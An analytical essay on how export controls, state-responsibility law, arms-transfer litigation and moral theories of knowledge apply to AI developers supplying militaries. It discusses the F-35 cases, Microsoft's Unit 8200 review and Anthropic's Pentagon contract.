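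Most general models would instead come under the EU's dual-use regulation, if they come under anything. Its list describes particular technologies in detail and seems to have no entry for general-purpose language models. But an exporter may still need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or the authorities tell it, that a buyer in a country under an arms embargo intends a military use. Another rule covers unlisted surveillance products that may be used for repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. It applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance, such as the monitoring system that Amesys sold to Libya. Authorities can also require a licence for technical assistance connected with listed items.

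The United States divides export controls between two departments. The State Department controls military items, including software directly related to them, and "defense services", which include helping foreigners to modify or use those items. An American engineer who helps a foreign army fit a general-purpose model into a controlled targeting system may therefore need approval even if exporting the model doesn't require it. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items and restricts Americans' support for military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and some other countries.

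*Mind the Gap (2024)*, a paper on the use of foundation models in surveillance and targeting, finds that AI has no unique component that a government could restrict without also impeding ordinary software. It recommends paying more attention to training data. That would help to identify a targeting model, since training on labelled strike footage is strong evidence of a military purpose. It would help less with a general model that an army adapts only by writing instructions for it.

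The United States has also tried to control general models, but for other reasons. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most powerful models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and exempted published weights. The new administration rescinded it in May.

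On 12 June 2026 the department went further, with a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties. The department has long used such letters, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

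Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In July the head of its export control bureau told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

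The episode shows that a government can control access to a hosted model within days. But it offers little reassurance to civilians abroad, because the order did not depend on any customer's record in war and applied equally to a Danish hospital and an army accused of atrocities. The apparent worry was the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The table applies these rules to an American or European company that supplies a foreign army, leaving aside sanctions and embargoes.

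| | Arms Trade Treaty | European controls | American controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, copied to the customer | Not covered | Usually no licence | Usually no licence, but Commerce can demand one |
| Model fine-tuned for targeting | Not covered unless built into a listed weapon | Probably needs a licence | Probably needs a licence |
| Remote access to a general model | Not covered | Usually no licence | Usually no licence, but Commerce demanded one in June 2026 |
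| Engineers who adapt a model for targeting | Not covered | May need a licence | Probably need a licence |

Remote access to a targeting model is the least settled case. The Commerce Department long advised that letting a foreigner run software on an American server does not export the software. European law counts making software available electronically as an export, but it is unclear whether this includes letting a customer use a program without receiving a copy. If remote use is not included, a company could avoid needing a licence for a targeting model by keeping the model on its own computers, which would make little sense.

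### When the exporting state is complicit

A state can also be responsible for helping another state to break international law. This rule is in Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats it as customary law. The assisting state is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act, and if the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The aid need not be weapons, so a government that gave an ally a language model to help it plan the bombing of a village could be as responsible as one that gave it bombs.

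Lawyers disagree about what state of mind Article 16 requires. Its text mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must give the aid "with a view to" facilitating the wrongful act. On the stricter reading, a government that knew of an ally's crimes but armed it for strategic reasons could argue that it never wanted the crimes to happen. Executives could make the same argument under the Rome Statute's purpose standard.

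Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions contains a broader duty, under which states undertake to respect the conventions and to "ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. The ICRC reads this as forbidding a state to supply weapons if the facts, or the customer's past behaviour, give it reason to expect that the customer will use them to violate the conventions. This applies even if the state neither wants the violations nor knows of a particular plan to commit them. The United States, among others, denies that the duty extends this far to other states' conduct.

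A government deciding whether to export missiles with a built-in target-recognition model might have reliable evidence that the buyer's air force deliberately bombed homes twice in the past year, but no information about its future plans. This evidence may not amount to knowledge under Article 6(3) that the buyer would use these missiles for such crimes. It should be enough for a refusal under the "clear risk" test, and probably under the ICRC's reading of the Geneva duty. Article 16 would apply only if the government sent the missiles and the air force then used them unlawfully, because a state can be responsible for assisting a wrong only if the wrong occurs.

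Article 6(3) concerns what a state knows when it authorises a transfer, whereas Article 16 concerns what it knows while it is helping. Under Article 16, a state that keeps providing a service may therefore become complicit later, as it learns more. This makes Article 16 better suited to software, because a hosted model needs somebody to keep it running, while a missile sale is largely complete at delivery.

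These duties belong to states. A private company's sale is not normally an act of its government, but a licence or subsidy for the sale may be. If the sale needs no licence, a victim may have no official decision to challenge. The control lists determine which exports need a licence, so their scope can also determine whether a judge ever considers an export.

### The F-35 in British and Dutch courts

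The most useful litigation on this subject concerns parts for the F-35, a fighter from an American-led programme that Israel has flown over Gaza. Eight partner countries build and maintain the aircraft, and Israel buys it as a customer. Parts go into a shared stock, the Global Spares Pool, which supplies all of these countries, including Israel. The Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), which acted for the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, put the British share of a new F-35 at 15 per cent of its value.

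On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended licences for military equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law, so there was a clear risk that it might use the equipment in serious violations. But the government exempted parts for the F-35 pool that nobody could identify as destined for Israel, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025) explains. The defence secretary had advised that it was impossible to cut off Israel alone, and that even a brief disruption of the whole programme "would have a profound impact on international peace and security".

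Al-Haq asked the High Court to overturn the exemption and lost on 30 June 2025. The Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025), which refused permission to appeal on 12 November, sets out the reasons. Parliament had not made the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva duty or the Genocide Convention part of domestic law in a way that let judges enforce them here. Defence and foreign relations were matters for ministers. Al-Haq also could not rely on the government's own licensing criteria, because the minister had openly decided to depart from them. The High Court also held that the exemption did not create the grave risk to life in Gaza, and that suspending the exports would not remove it.

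The decision concerned who may judge the exports and left open whether they breached international law, as GLAN stressed afterwards. Oddly, the government accepted that its own risk test was met. A supplier could take the outcome as permission under British law, but hardly as evidence that its parts were harmless.

Dutch judges were stricter about exports of F-35 parts. A Dutch warehouse at Woensdrecht sends these parts directly to several countries, formerly including Israel. According to the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2024), the office that advises the Dutch Supreme Court, the parts belong to the United States until someone fits them to an aircraft. After October 2023 the Dutch government reviewed its general licence and let the exports continue. Oxfam Novib and other organisations sued, and in February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered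 the exports to stop. WorldECR (2025) reported that government lawyers had argued a ban would be pointless because the Americans would deliver the parts anyway.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) partly reversed the appeal court's ruling on 3 October 2025. It held that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, and gave the minister six weeks to do it. The minister did not have to reassess a licence already granted, but having chosen to do so, had to apply the "clear risk" test and stop the exports if it was met. Dutch law, unlike British law, made the international criteria binding. The Dutch government (2025) acknowledged that it could no longer consider wider foreign policy interests in the assessment, the same interests that had justified the British exemption.

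Dutch ministers have kept the ban on sending parts from the Netherlands to Israel at each review since. In a letter of 14 November 2025, they kept it because it was too early to tell whether the month-old ceasefire in Gaza would last (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025)). They kept it again in May 2026 and promised another review within six months (Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026)).

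Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the Supreme Court's finding that states need not reassess old licences. It objects that the judges concentrated on the wording of the treaty and the EU rules and paid much less attention to their purpose. The wording does support the judges, because both texts only encourage reassessment. But the finding lets a government avoid the risk test altogether by never looking at a licence again. That seems a strange result, especially for a permanent licence like the Dutch one, which dated from 2016.

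### Nicaragua v. Germany

In March 2024, Nicaragua brought a case against Germany at the ICJ, accusing it of failing to prevent genocide in Gaza, of contributing to it, and of breaching humanitarian law (Talmon, 2025, in *Nicaragua v. Germany*). Germany denies this. Nicaragua alleged that Germany had authorised €326 million in military exports to Israel in 2023, most of it after the war began (JURIST, *ICJ declines to halt German military aid to Israel*, 2024). Germany answered that almost all the licences since October 2023 were for equipment other than "war weapons", and that new approvals had fallen to about €1 million in March 2024. The few licences for war weapons included one for 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons.

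On 30 April 2024 the court declined to order Germany to stop, finding that the circumstances did not require it. But it also refused to dismiss the case at that stage, and it reminded all states to avoid the risk that arms they transfer might be used to violate the conventions. The reference to risk suggests that a supplier's duty begins well before it knows of a planned crime. However, this was a general remark in a preliminary order, and the court has not yet applied it to anyone.

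Germany then objected that the court lacked jurisdiction over much of the claim. One dispute is about the principle, from the 1954 *Monetary Gold* case, that the court may not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of an absent state (discussed in Longobardo, 2026, *The Monetary Gold Principle and Preliminary Objections*). Israel is not a party to this case, and the court could hardly find that Germany assisted Israeli violations without first finding that Israel committed them. Hearings on the objections ended on 10 September 2026 (McIntyre, 2026, *Schrödinger's Breach*). Van den Berg reported for Reuters that a ruling on jurisdiction was expected later in the year and that one on the merits would take years. By early December the court had apparently not ruled.

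If Germany wins on this point, it will be hard to sue any state for supplying AI to an ally's unlawful campaign unless the ally also accepts the court's jurisdiction. The principle would matter less to a claim that the supplier broke its own duty, such as a duty to assess risk, because the judges might not need to decide what the ally did.

### Parts that nobody can trace

General AI models resemble the pooled parts in that a company may supply something many users share without knowing which of them will use it in an attack. Even metal parts with serial numbers are difficult to track. In November 2026 the Dutch parliament asked ministers to respond to a news report that China had obtained sensitive F-35 components, and they replied by describing how the pool works (Dutch government's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’* (2026)).

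Britain and the Netherlands got different results partly because they had different places in the supply chain. British factories supplied a shared pool of parts, so their government could only supply everyone or nobody. The Dutch warehouse sent parts to named countries, so it could stop supplying just one. Even so, the ban did not cover parts that went from the Netherlands to other countries.

A developer that hosts a model and gives each customer its own account looks more like the warehouse, because it can block one army and keep serving the rest. If an integrator instead chooses to route several armies' requests through one shared account, it recreates the British problem. A licensing authority could prevent this by requiring separate accounts and records for each army. Building traceability into software is much easier than renegotiating an eight-country aircraft programme.

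The British case also shows why it matters to ask who might misuse a model before allied armies build it into their command systems, while refusing one customer is still easy. Ministers kept the F-35 exports going by arguing that the programme was too closely integrated for Britain to withhold parts from one customer. A model integrated into allied command systems would invite the same argument.

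Neither case supports a rule that all suppliers of untraceable components are complicit, or that not knowing the final aircraft removes the risk. The British government found a clear risk without knowing which part would end up in which jet. A regulator could likewise judge the risk of supplying an AI model from the army's record and the model's function, without waiting for proof that the model contributed to a particular strike.

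### How far is a model like a weapon?

*The LLM Mirage (2026)* argues that a model's architecture and training compute do not make it a weapon, but that it can become one when someone develops, modifies or deploys it to produce military effects. The paper therefore recommends regulating AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects, as the law of war does. A threshold of 10^26 training operations is a poor guide to a model's danger to civilians, because a small model that recognises vehicles in drone footage may contribute more to a bombing than the largest chatbot.

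Regulating by use is harder to administer, however. A customs officer can recognise a howitzer but cannot tell from a model file whether it will serve a hospital, a targeting cell or both. This difficulty is the most important weakness in the analogy with weapons. Requiring a licence for every missile is fair, but requiring one for every general model would burden thousands of harmless customers to reach a few armies, as the June order briefly did.

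Copying also weakens the analogy with arms, because a government that licenses 100 rifles risks the misuse of only those 100, while one set of weights can be copied any number of times. Licensing works badly once the weights are public, so for open-weight models the only useful decision comes before release.

Models that stay under the developer's control differ from weapons in other ways that favour more review. Developers update them, so the system in use a year after a licence may have abilities that no official assessed. The customer can also change what a model does by connecting it to new data. A tool that an army bought to translate radio traffic can start to suggest targets without any new export. The supplier can still withdraw a hosted model, so reassessing its licence could change what happens. The Dutch Supreme Court's rule against compulsory reassessment therefore fits hosted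 AI badly.

Governments could reasonably exempt general models from licensing and require licences for versions adapted to targeting, for remote access to those versions and for the engineers who support them. Each licence could name the user and the permitted tasks, and expire after a year, or sooner if the model's function changes. Credible evidence of serious violations would trigger an earlier review under the "clear risk" test.

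Armies will object that they can't depend on software that a foreign official might switch off, and the allied users who lost Fable and Mythos overnight would probably sympathise. Notice periods, and exceptions for defensive functions such as missile warning, would answer much of that objection. They wouldn't satisfy a customer that wants guaranteed supply regardless of its conduct, but a government that applies the "clear risk" test can't promise that for shells either.

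## How much must a developer know about the use of its model?

A government that applies the "clear risk" test can refuse to export a targeting tool without knowing of any planned crime. Blaming a developer for a killing usually requires more than a risk, because people who contribute to a harm without realising it often have a good excuse. Whether a developer has that excuse depends on its state of mind, which facts it knew, and why it didn't know the rest.

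### From purpose to blameless ignorance

Suppose a developer supplies an air force with a model that summarises intercepted phone calls. Some officers use the summaries to find out when families are at home, and then bomb the homes to kill them. The developer's executives could be in any of six states of mind.

| State of mind | What the executives think and do |
|---|---|
| Purpose | They want the families dead, and improve the summaries to help the officers. |
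| Knowledge | They have read messages in which the officers describe the attacks. They don't want the deaths, but they renew the contract. |
| Wilful blindness | An engineer warns them that this is probably happening. They tell the engineer not to open the messages that would confirm it. |
| Recklessness | They realise that there is a serious risk of such attacks, and carry on regardless. |
| Negligence | The risk never occurs to them, although reliable reports about this air force should have alerted them. |
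| Blameless ignorance | They study the air force's record, ask sensible questions and get convincing but false answers. |

The model and the deaths are the same in every case. Executives who act with purpose meet every legal test for an accomplice's state of mind, while those who merely know may escape liability under the Rome Statute's purpose standard. Negligent executives are unlikely to be prosecuted for war crimes, but relatives of the dead could still blame them and perhaps sue.

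The table is only a rough ranking of blame. Executives who recklessly endanger a whole city for a bonus may deserve more blame than executives who know about one unlawful attack and stay because their missile warnings are saving thousands of people. Executives' position in the table can also change within days. Once they have received the engineer's warning and read the messages, they can't plead ignorance about anything they supply afterward.

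### Knowing about the war and knowing about the crime

Critics who write that a company "knew" may mean it knew that its customer fights wars, that the customer commits crimes, that the customer uses the model in operations where it commits crimes, or that the model assists a particular crime. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. A newspaper report of a massacre shows that an army commits crimes, but the army might use the model only to order spare parts.

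Knowing that an army fights wars gives little basis for blaming a developer, since the army may fight them lawfully. A developer that knows the army commits crimes has a strong reason to find out what the army uses the model for. If it learns that the army uses the model in criminal operations, it needs a very good justification for continuing, even if it can't name a single victim. Armies rarely tell suppliers about individual strikes, so excusing every supplier that lacks this information would excuse nearly all of them.

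Courts generally require a closer connection to the harm than general knowledge that a product is being misused. In *Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies' general knowledge that Islamic State used their platforms was not enough to make them liable for one of its attacks.

### Avoiding the answer

The leading American case on wilful blindness concerns a deep fryer with a cool outer surface, patented by the French company SEB. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where SEB sold it without American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems but did not mention the copying. The lawyer found no problem, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to a company that resold them in the United States.

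In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), eight of the nine justices treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowing about the patent. Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Establishes Willful Blindness Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* quotes their two requirements: defendants must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and they must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The justices rejected the lower court's test, which asked only whether the defendant, Pentalpha, was deliberately indifferent to a known risk and so could cover people who were merely reckless.

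The law firm Finnegan explains that the justices could see only one motive for keeping the lawyer in the dark, which was to be able to deny knowledge later. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented because he thought wilful blindness was not knowledge. The ruling could matter well beyond patents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before held that wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the holding may extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. (The Rome Statute does not mention wilful blindness, so its status at the International Criminal Court is less certain.)

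The executives who stop their engineer from opening the messages meet both requirements. Executives who suspect nothing and never ask don't meet either one, even if they are very careless. A developer that commissions an outside review but withholds its engineers' emails from the reviewers would be in much the same position as Pentalpha.

If a cloud company protects privacy by never reading any customer's data, it has not adopted that policy to avoid learning about one army's crimes. The policy would look much more suspicious if the company introduced it for that army shortly after a warning.

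### When ignorance is itself blameworthy

Wilful blindness applies only to people who suspect the truth, and many suppliers will sincerely say that they never did. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, John presses a button that starts a treadmill and makes Mary fall. He seems to have an excuse if he did not realise what the button would do, unless he is to blame for not realising. The same applies to an engineer who fixes a bug in the call summariser, unaware that officers use it to find families.

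Philosophers disagree about how wide the exception is. Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. On this view, the negligent executives are to blame only if they realised that they ought to check the air force's record and did not. Rosen adds that nobody can ever be sure that another person knowingly acted wrongly, so nobody ever knows that anyone is blameworthy.

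FitzPatrick replies in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that people can be culpable for their ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong. They may have had the ability and opportunity to know better but failed to do so because they voluntarily indulged a vice such as laziness or arrogance.

FitzPatrick's view seems better, at least for companies. In a large company, the salespeople may assume that the lawyers have checked a customer, while the lawyers assume that the salespeople have. Nobody knowingly neglects a duty, so Rosen would have to excuse them all. Yet the company had the money and staff to check, and could have read the newspapers. Rosen's view is more attractive when applied to a junior employee who had no reason to think that checking was part of the job.

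Executives might also know all the facts and sincerely believe that bombing the families is right. Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) argues that such moral ignorance is generally no excuse. Some executives may correctly believe, from a leak they can't confirm, that the officers are using their model to kill families. They could say that they did not strictly know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports a plausible argument that lacking knowledge is no excuse for people who believe that what they are doing is wrong.

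The case is harder when a developer never asks the air force how it will use the model, but the officers would have lied convincingly if asked. The developer is still wrong not to ask, because it could not have known that the answers would be useless. But asking would not have prevented the deaths, which is a reason to blame this developer less for them than one that would have received an honest answer and stopped if it had asked.

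### What Microsoft learned, and when

Microsoft has published more than most suppliers about how it investigated the use of its products and what it found. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. But the company acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does on other companies' clouds. Fortune reported that Microsoft did not answer when asked whether the reviewers consulted the Israeli military.

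Microsoft also said it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others. So the company could judge a military customer's requests one at a time, at least on a small scale.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Unit 8200's archive of phone calls on Azure (Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025)). On 15 August Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. By 25 September Microsoft had found enough evidence to disable some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Smith told staff that the investigators relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages rather than the ministry's files. He said the evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

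Microsoft's lack of access to the calls therefore only partly excuses what it missed in May. Some of the evidence was probably already in its records, since Unit 8200 had built its archive over years. But heavy storage use is not suspicious in itself, and the reviewers had no specific allegation about Dutch servers to test. The public evidence fits negligence at headquarters better than wilful blindness. No one has shown that the company's leaders believed the surveillance was probably happening and avoided confirming it.

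In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary, would leave at the end of the month. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises the subsidiary's growth and does not mention an inquiry. But Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that Haimovich left after investigators from headquarters examined the subsidiary's work for the defence ministry, and that several managers in its governance department left too. The investigators were looking into a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft temporarily put the subsidiary under its French management and declined to comment on the report.

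The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* calls these steps "extremely meaningful". The employee group No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to conceal its actions, according to The National (2026). In August Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, as its general manager in Israel (Globes, *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager*, 2026).

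If the claim about the local managers is true, it is hard to say what "Microsoft" knew. American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, but a subsidiary is legally a separate company. Even if the executives in Washington State did not know, they could be morally at fault for letting the people who earned money from a military customer decide what to tell headquarters about it.

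Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, partly supports this concern. The company promises closer review of national security contracts before signing, regular reviews afterwards and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances outside the United States. That could matter a lot, because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may know things they are not allowed to tell their managers.

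Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish Covington's factual findings. The summary gives them in one paragraph that mostly repeats the September announcement. The company still supplies the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation.

### Is it wrong to accept a contract that prevents inspection?

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. He replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He also said he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision.

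The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know that the military obeyed the principle. This is a little too strong. Amodei could reasonably infer that a human approved the strike, because Anthropic's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and, in published accounts of Central Command's targeting process, military staff choose the targets. Pentagon policy doesn't guarantee that a human selects every target, since it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Amodei had much less basis for judging whether the person who approved the strike had the time and information to question the software's output, which matters more to the value of the approval.

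Anthropic knew less about its customer's use than Microsoft, which at least had records of storage on its own machines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Anthropic had told a federal appeals court much the same in April (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). By June, Anthropic's leaders knew from the press that Central Command was using Claude in the Iran campaign, but nobody has shown that they knew of any contribution by Claude to a particular unlawful strike.

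However, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude on these terms. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for a choice that leaves a person ignorant later, such as a doctor's decision to stop reading medical journals. Signing a classified contract can be a benighting act, because the developer can foresee that it won't be able to see how the army uses the model.

Armies have good reasons to keep suppliers from seeing how a model is used. If a developer's staff could read the targeting prompts, a single leak could get soldiers or informants killed. The army also imposes this secrecy, so accepting it is not like Pentalpha's decision to keep its own lawyer uninformed. But a developer usually understands its model's failures better than the army does, and neither can fix a failure that only the army sees and nobody reports.

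Accepting such a contract seems permissible if the developer has good reason to trust the army and an independent party can inspect what the developer can't. Before signing, the developer should ask for substitutes for direct access, such as reports of serious errors or audits by people with security clearances. The Pentagon's version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt, although Anthropic can't see the scores. Auditors could compare these scores with the prompts and give the company a summary that reveals no targets. A developer that has credible evidence of crimes, knows that nobody will check, and signs anyway is at least reckless.

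A developer's reasons for trusting a military customer can also disappear after the contract is signed. Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff after Anthropic had begun supplying Claude. Once a developer that had relied on those staff learned of the cuts, it had reason to ask who was now doing their work.

A developer may be penalized for asking how a customer uses its model. An unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software vendor about the use of the company's technology in one operation, and the Pentagon later cited this among its reasons for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The judge noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. A developer that expects to be punished for asking is partly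 excused for staying silent, but it also has less reason to trust the customer.

Even legislators struggled to get answers about Minab. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a limit on Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. So it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for not finding out what happened that morning. It is fairer to ask whether Anthropic requested enough access before the war, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

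### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should carry out human rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and answering for harms linked to its business. The Principles are not binding law, but many companies, including Microsoft, have adopted them as a standard. They distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm.

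A developer causes harm itself if it takes people's private messages without consent to train its model. It contributes to harm if it builds a tool to identify journalists and the police use that tool to jail them. If it instead sells a general model to an integrator, which builds the same tool for the police without the developer's help, the harm is directly linked to the developer's product through a business relationship.

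Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help to remedy it. A company whose product is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over the people responsible, and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but does not have to provide a remedy itself. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, saw no sharp line between contribution and linkage. He thought the distinction depended on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how well it responded. A developer that is at first only linked to an army's abuses can therefore become a contributor if it continues to supply its model after learning of them.

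Microsoft's summary mentions all three kinds of involvement but does not specify which applied to Unit 8200, and it offers nothing to the people whose calls the unit recorded. If Microsoft's engineers helped plan the archive, as The Guardian reported, "contributed" is the better description, and the principles would then call for a remedy.

UN experts expect companies to carry out heightened due diligence in wars and occupations. A company should study the conflict as well as its own effects on people's rights, including who is fighting, what each side has done and how its product could make things worse, and it should review the situation more often. On 1 July 2025, before The Guardian's report, 59 Microsoft shareholders asked the company to assess whether its existing due diligence process was effective, including for military customers (*Risky Business*, a briefing for investors). Microsoft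 has since acknowledged that it could strengthen its diligence in conflict areas and is re-examining what should trigger extra checks.

### Albanese's findings on technology companies

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, argued in 2025 that the time for due diligence had passed. In *From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide*, she found that Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon gave Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology. She also found reasonable grounds to believe that Palantir had supplied predictive policing technology, military software infrastructure and its AI Platform. She called on companies to withdraw from business linked to abuses and on prosecutors to investigate executives.

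Albanese goes furthest in her finding about Palantir's state of mind. Palantir's board met in Tel Aviv in January 2024 to show solidarity with Israel. In 2025 its chief executive, Alex Karp, responded to an accusation that the company's technology killed Palestinians by saying that this was true, but that those killed were mostly terrorists. Albanese took both events as signs that Palantir's executives had knowledge and purpose regarding Israel's unlawful use of force.

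That conclusion is hasty. Karp's answer suggests he knew the technology helped kill people and approved of killing those he considered terrorists, but it is weak evidence that he wanted or knew of unlawful killings. It could help show recklessness if he also had reason to think many of the dead were civilians and did nothing to find out.

Some of the companies replied to Albanese's office, but she did not publish their answers. Palantir has separately denied any role in Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems. A spokesperson for Google co-founder Sergey Brin called the report biased and misleading, and Israel's mission in Geneva rejected it as legally groundless and defamatory. In July, the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese, partly over her letters to American companies. As a special rapporteur, Albanese is an independent expert who can't compel witnesses or documents, so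 her findings about what executives knew remain allegations.

### What a developer should ask, and when

Before supplying an army, a developer should ask which unit will use the model, for what task, and what credible investigators have found about that unit. It should also ask who will check the output, how long they will have, who will be able to see serious errors, and whether anyone will be allowed to tell the developer about them. Anthropic's experience suggests that the contract should give the developer the right to ask these questions.

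A developer should watch for changes in how its model is used. A sudden rise in use proves nothing, but it is worth asking about, as is a request to connect a translation model to a target database. Staff who work with the customer should report to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the contract. A developer that can't see any usage should ask the integrator and the army at fixed intervals whether the task, the users or the checks have changed.

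After a credible report of abuse, the developer should preserve its records, give all of them to the investigators, and ask its military customer specific questions with a deadline. A report is credible if it identifies the unit and the system and comes from people in a position to know, even if it doesn't prove a crime. The developer should also search its own billing records and messages before it says that it can't see what happened. If the customer refuses to answer, that doesn't prove a crime, since it may be protecting real secrets. But if the developer then tells the public that it has found no evidence of harm, it must add that the customer refused to answer its questions.

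## How much control must a developer have over the use of its model?

A developer that learns its model is helping an army kill civilians may be able to close the army's account quickly, or it may have handed over a copy long ago and have no way to stop the army from using it. A developer can control some things about a model and not others, and it sometimes gives up control on purpose. Both facts complicate the argument, which suppliers who have lost control often make, that nobody can be responsible for what they can't control.

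### Four kinds of control

Suppose an army wants a model to summarise reports from drone operators. The developer controls the model's design, since it chooses the training data and can train the model to decline certain requests. It controls access if it can decide whether this army gets the model. It controls particular uses if it can block a request to rank houses for bombing while allowing one about fuel. It controls continued supply if it can later end the army's access.

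A developer may have one of these powers without the others, depending largely on how the model reaches the user. The table shows typical arrangements, though a contract can change any of them.

| Route | What the developer can see | What it can refuse or change | Can it withdraw the model? | When its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Download counts at most | What it publishes | No | On release |
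| Its own commercial interface | Requests and answers, within its privacy rules | Customers, requests and the model itself | Yes, one account at a time | When the user has the answer |
| Another company's cloud | Often only total use | Terms with the cloud company, and new versions | Usually, with the cloud company's help | When the contract leaves the choice to the cloud company |
| Classified deployment | Often nothing | The model before delivery, and later updates | Only if it still runs part of the system | Often on installation |
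| Integrator's product | The integrator's use, but rarely its customers' | The integrator as a customer | Yes if it hosts the model, but perhaps for all the integrator's customers at once | When the integrator has its own copy |

These routes can overlap. The Pentagon got Claude through an integrator, on a classified network, on another company's cloud.

Developers sometimes use their control over access. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It seems to have had much less power over the Pentagon. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (AI News, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, told a court that Anthropic had never been able to stop Claude, alter it or shut off the military's access. Axios reported that in April the company told an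 appeals court it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the government claimed Anthropic could control how the military used its technology.

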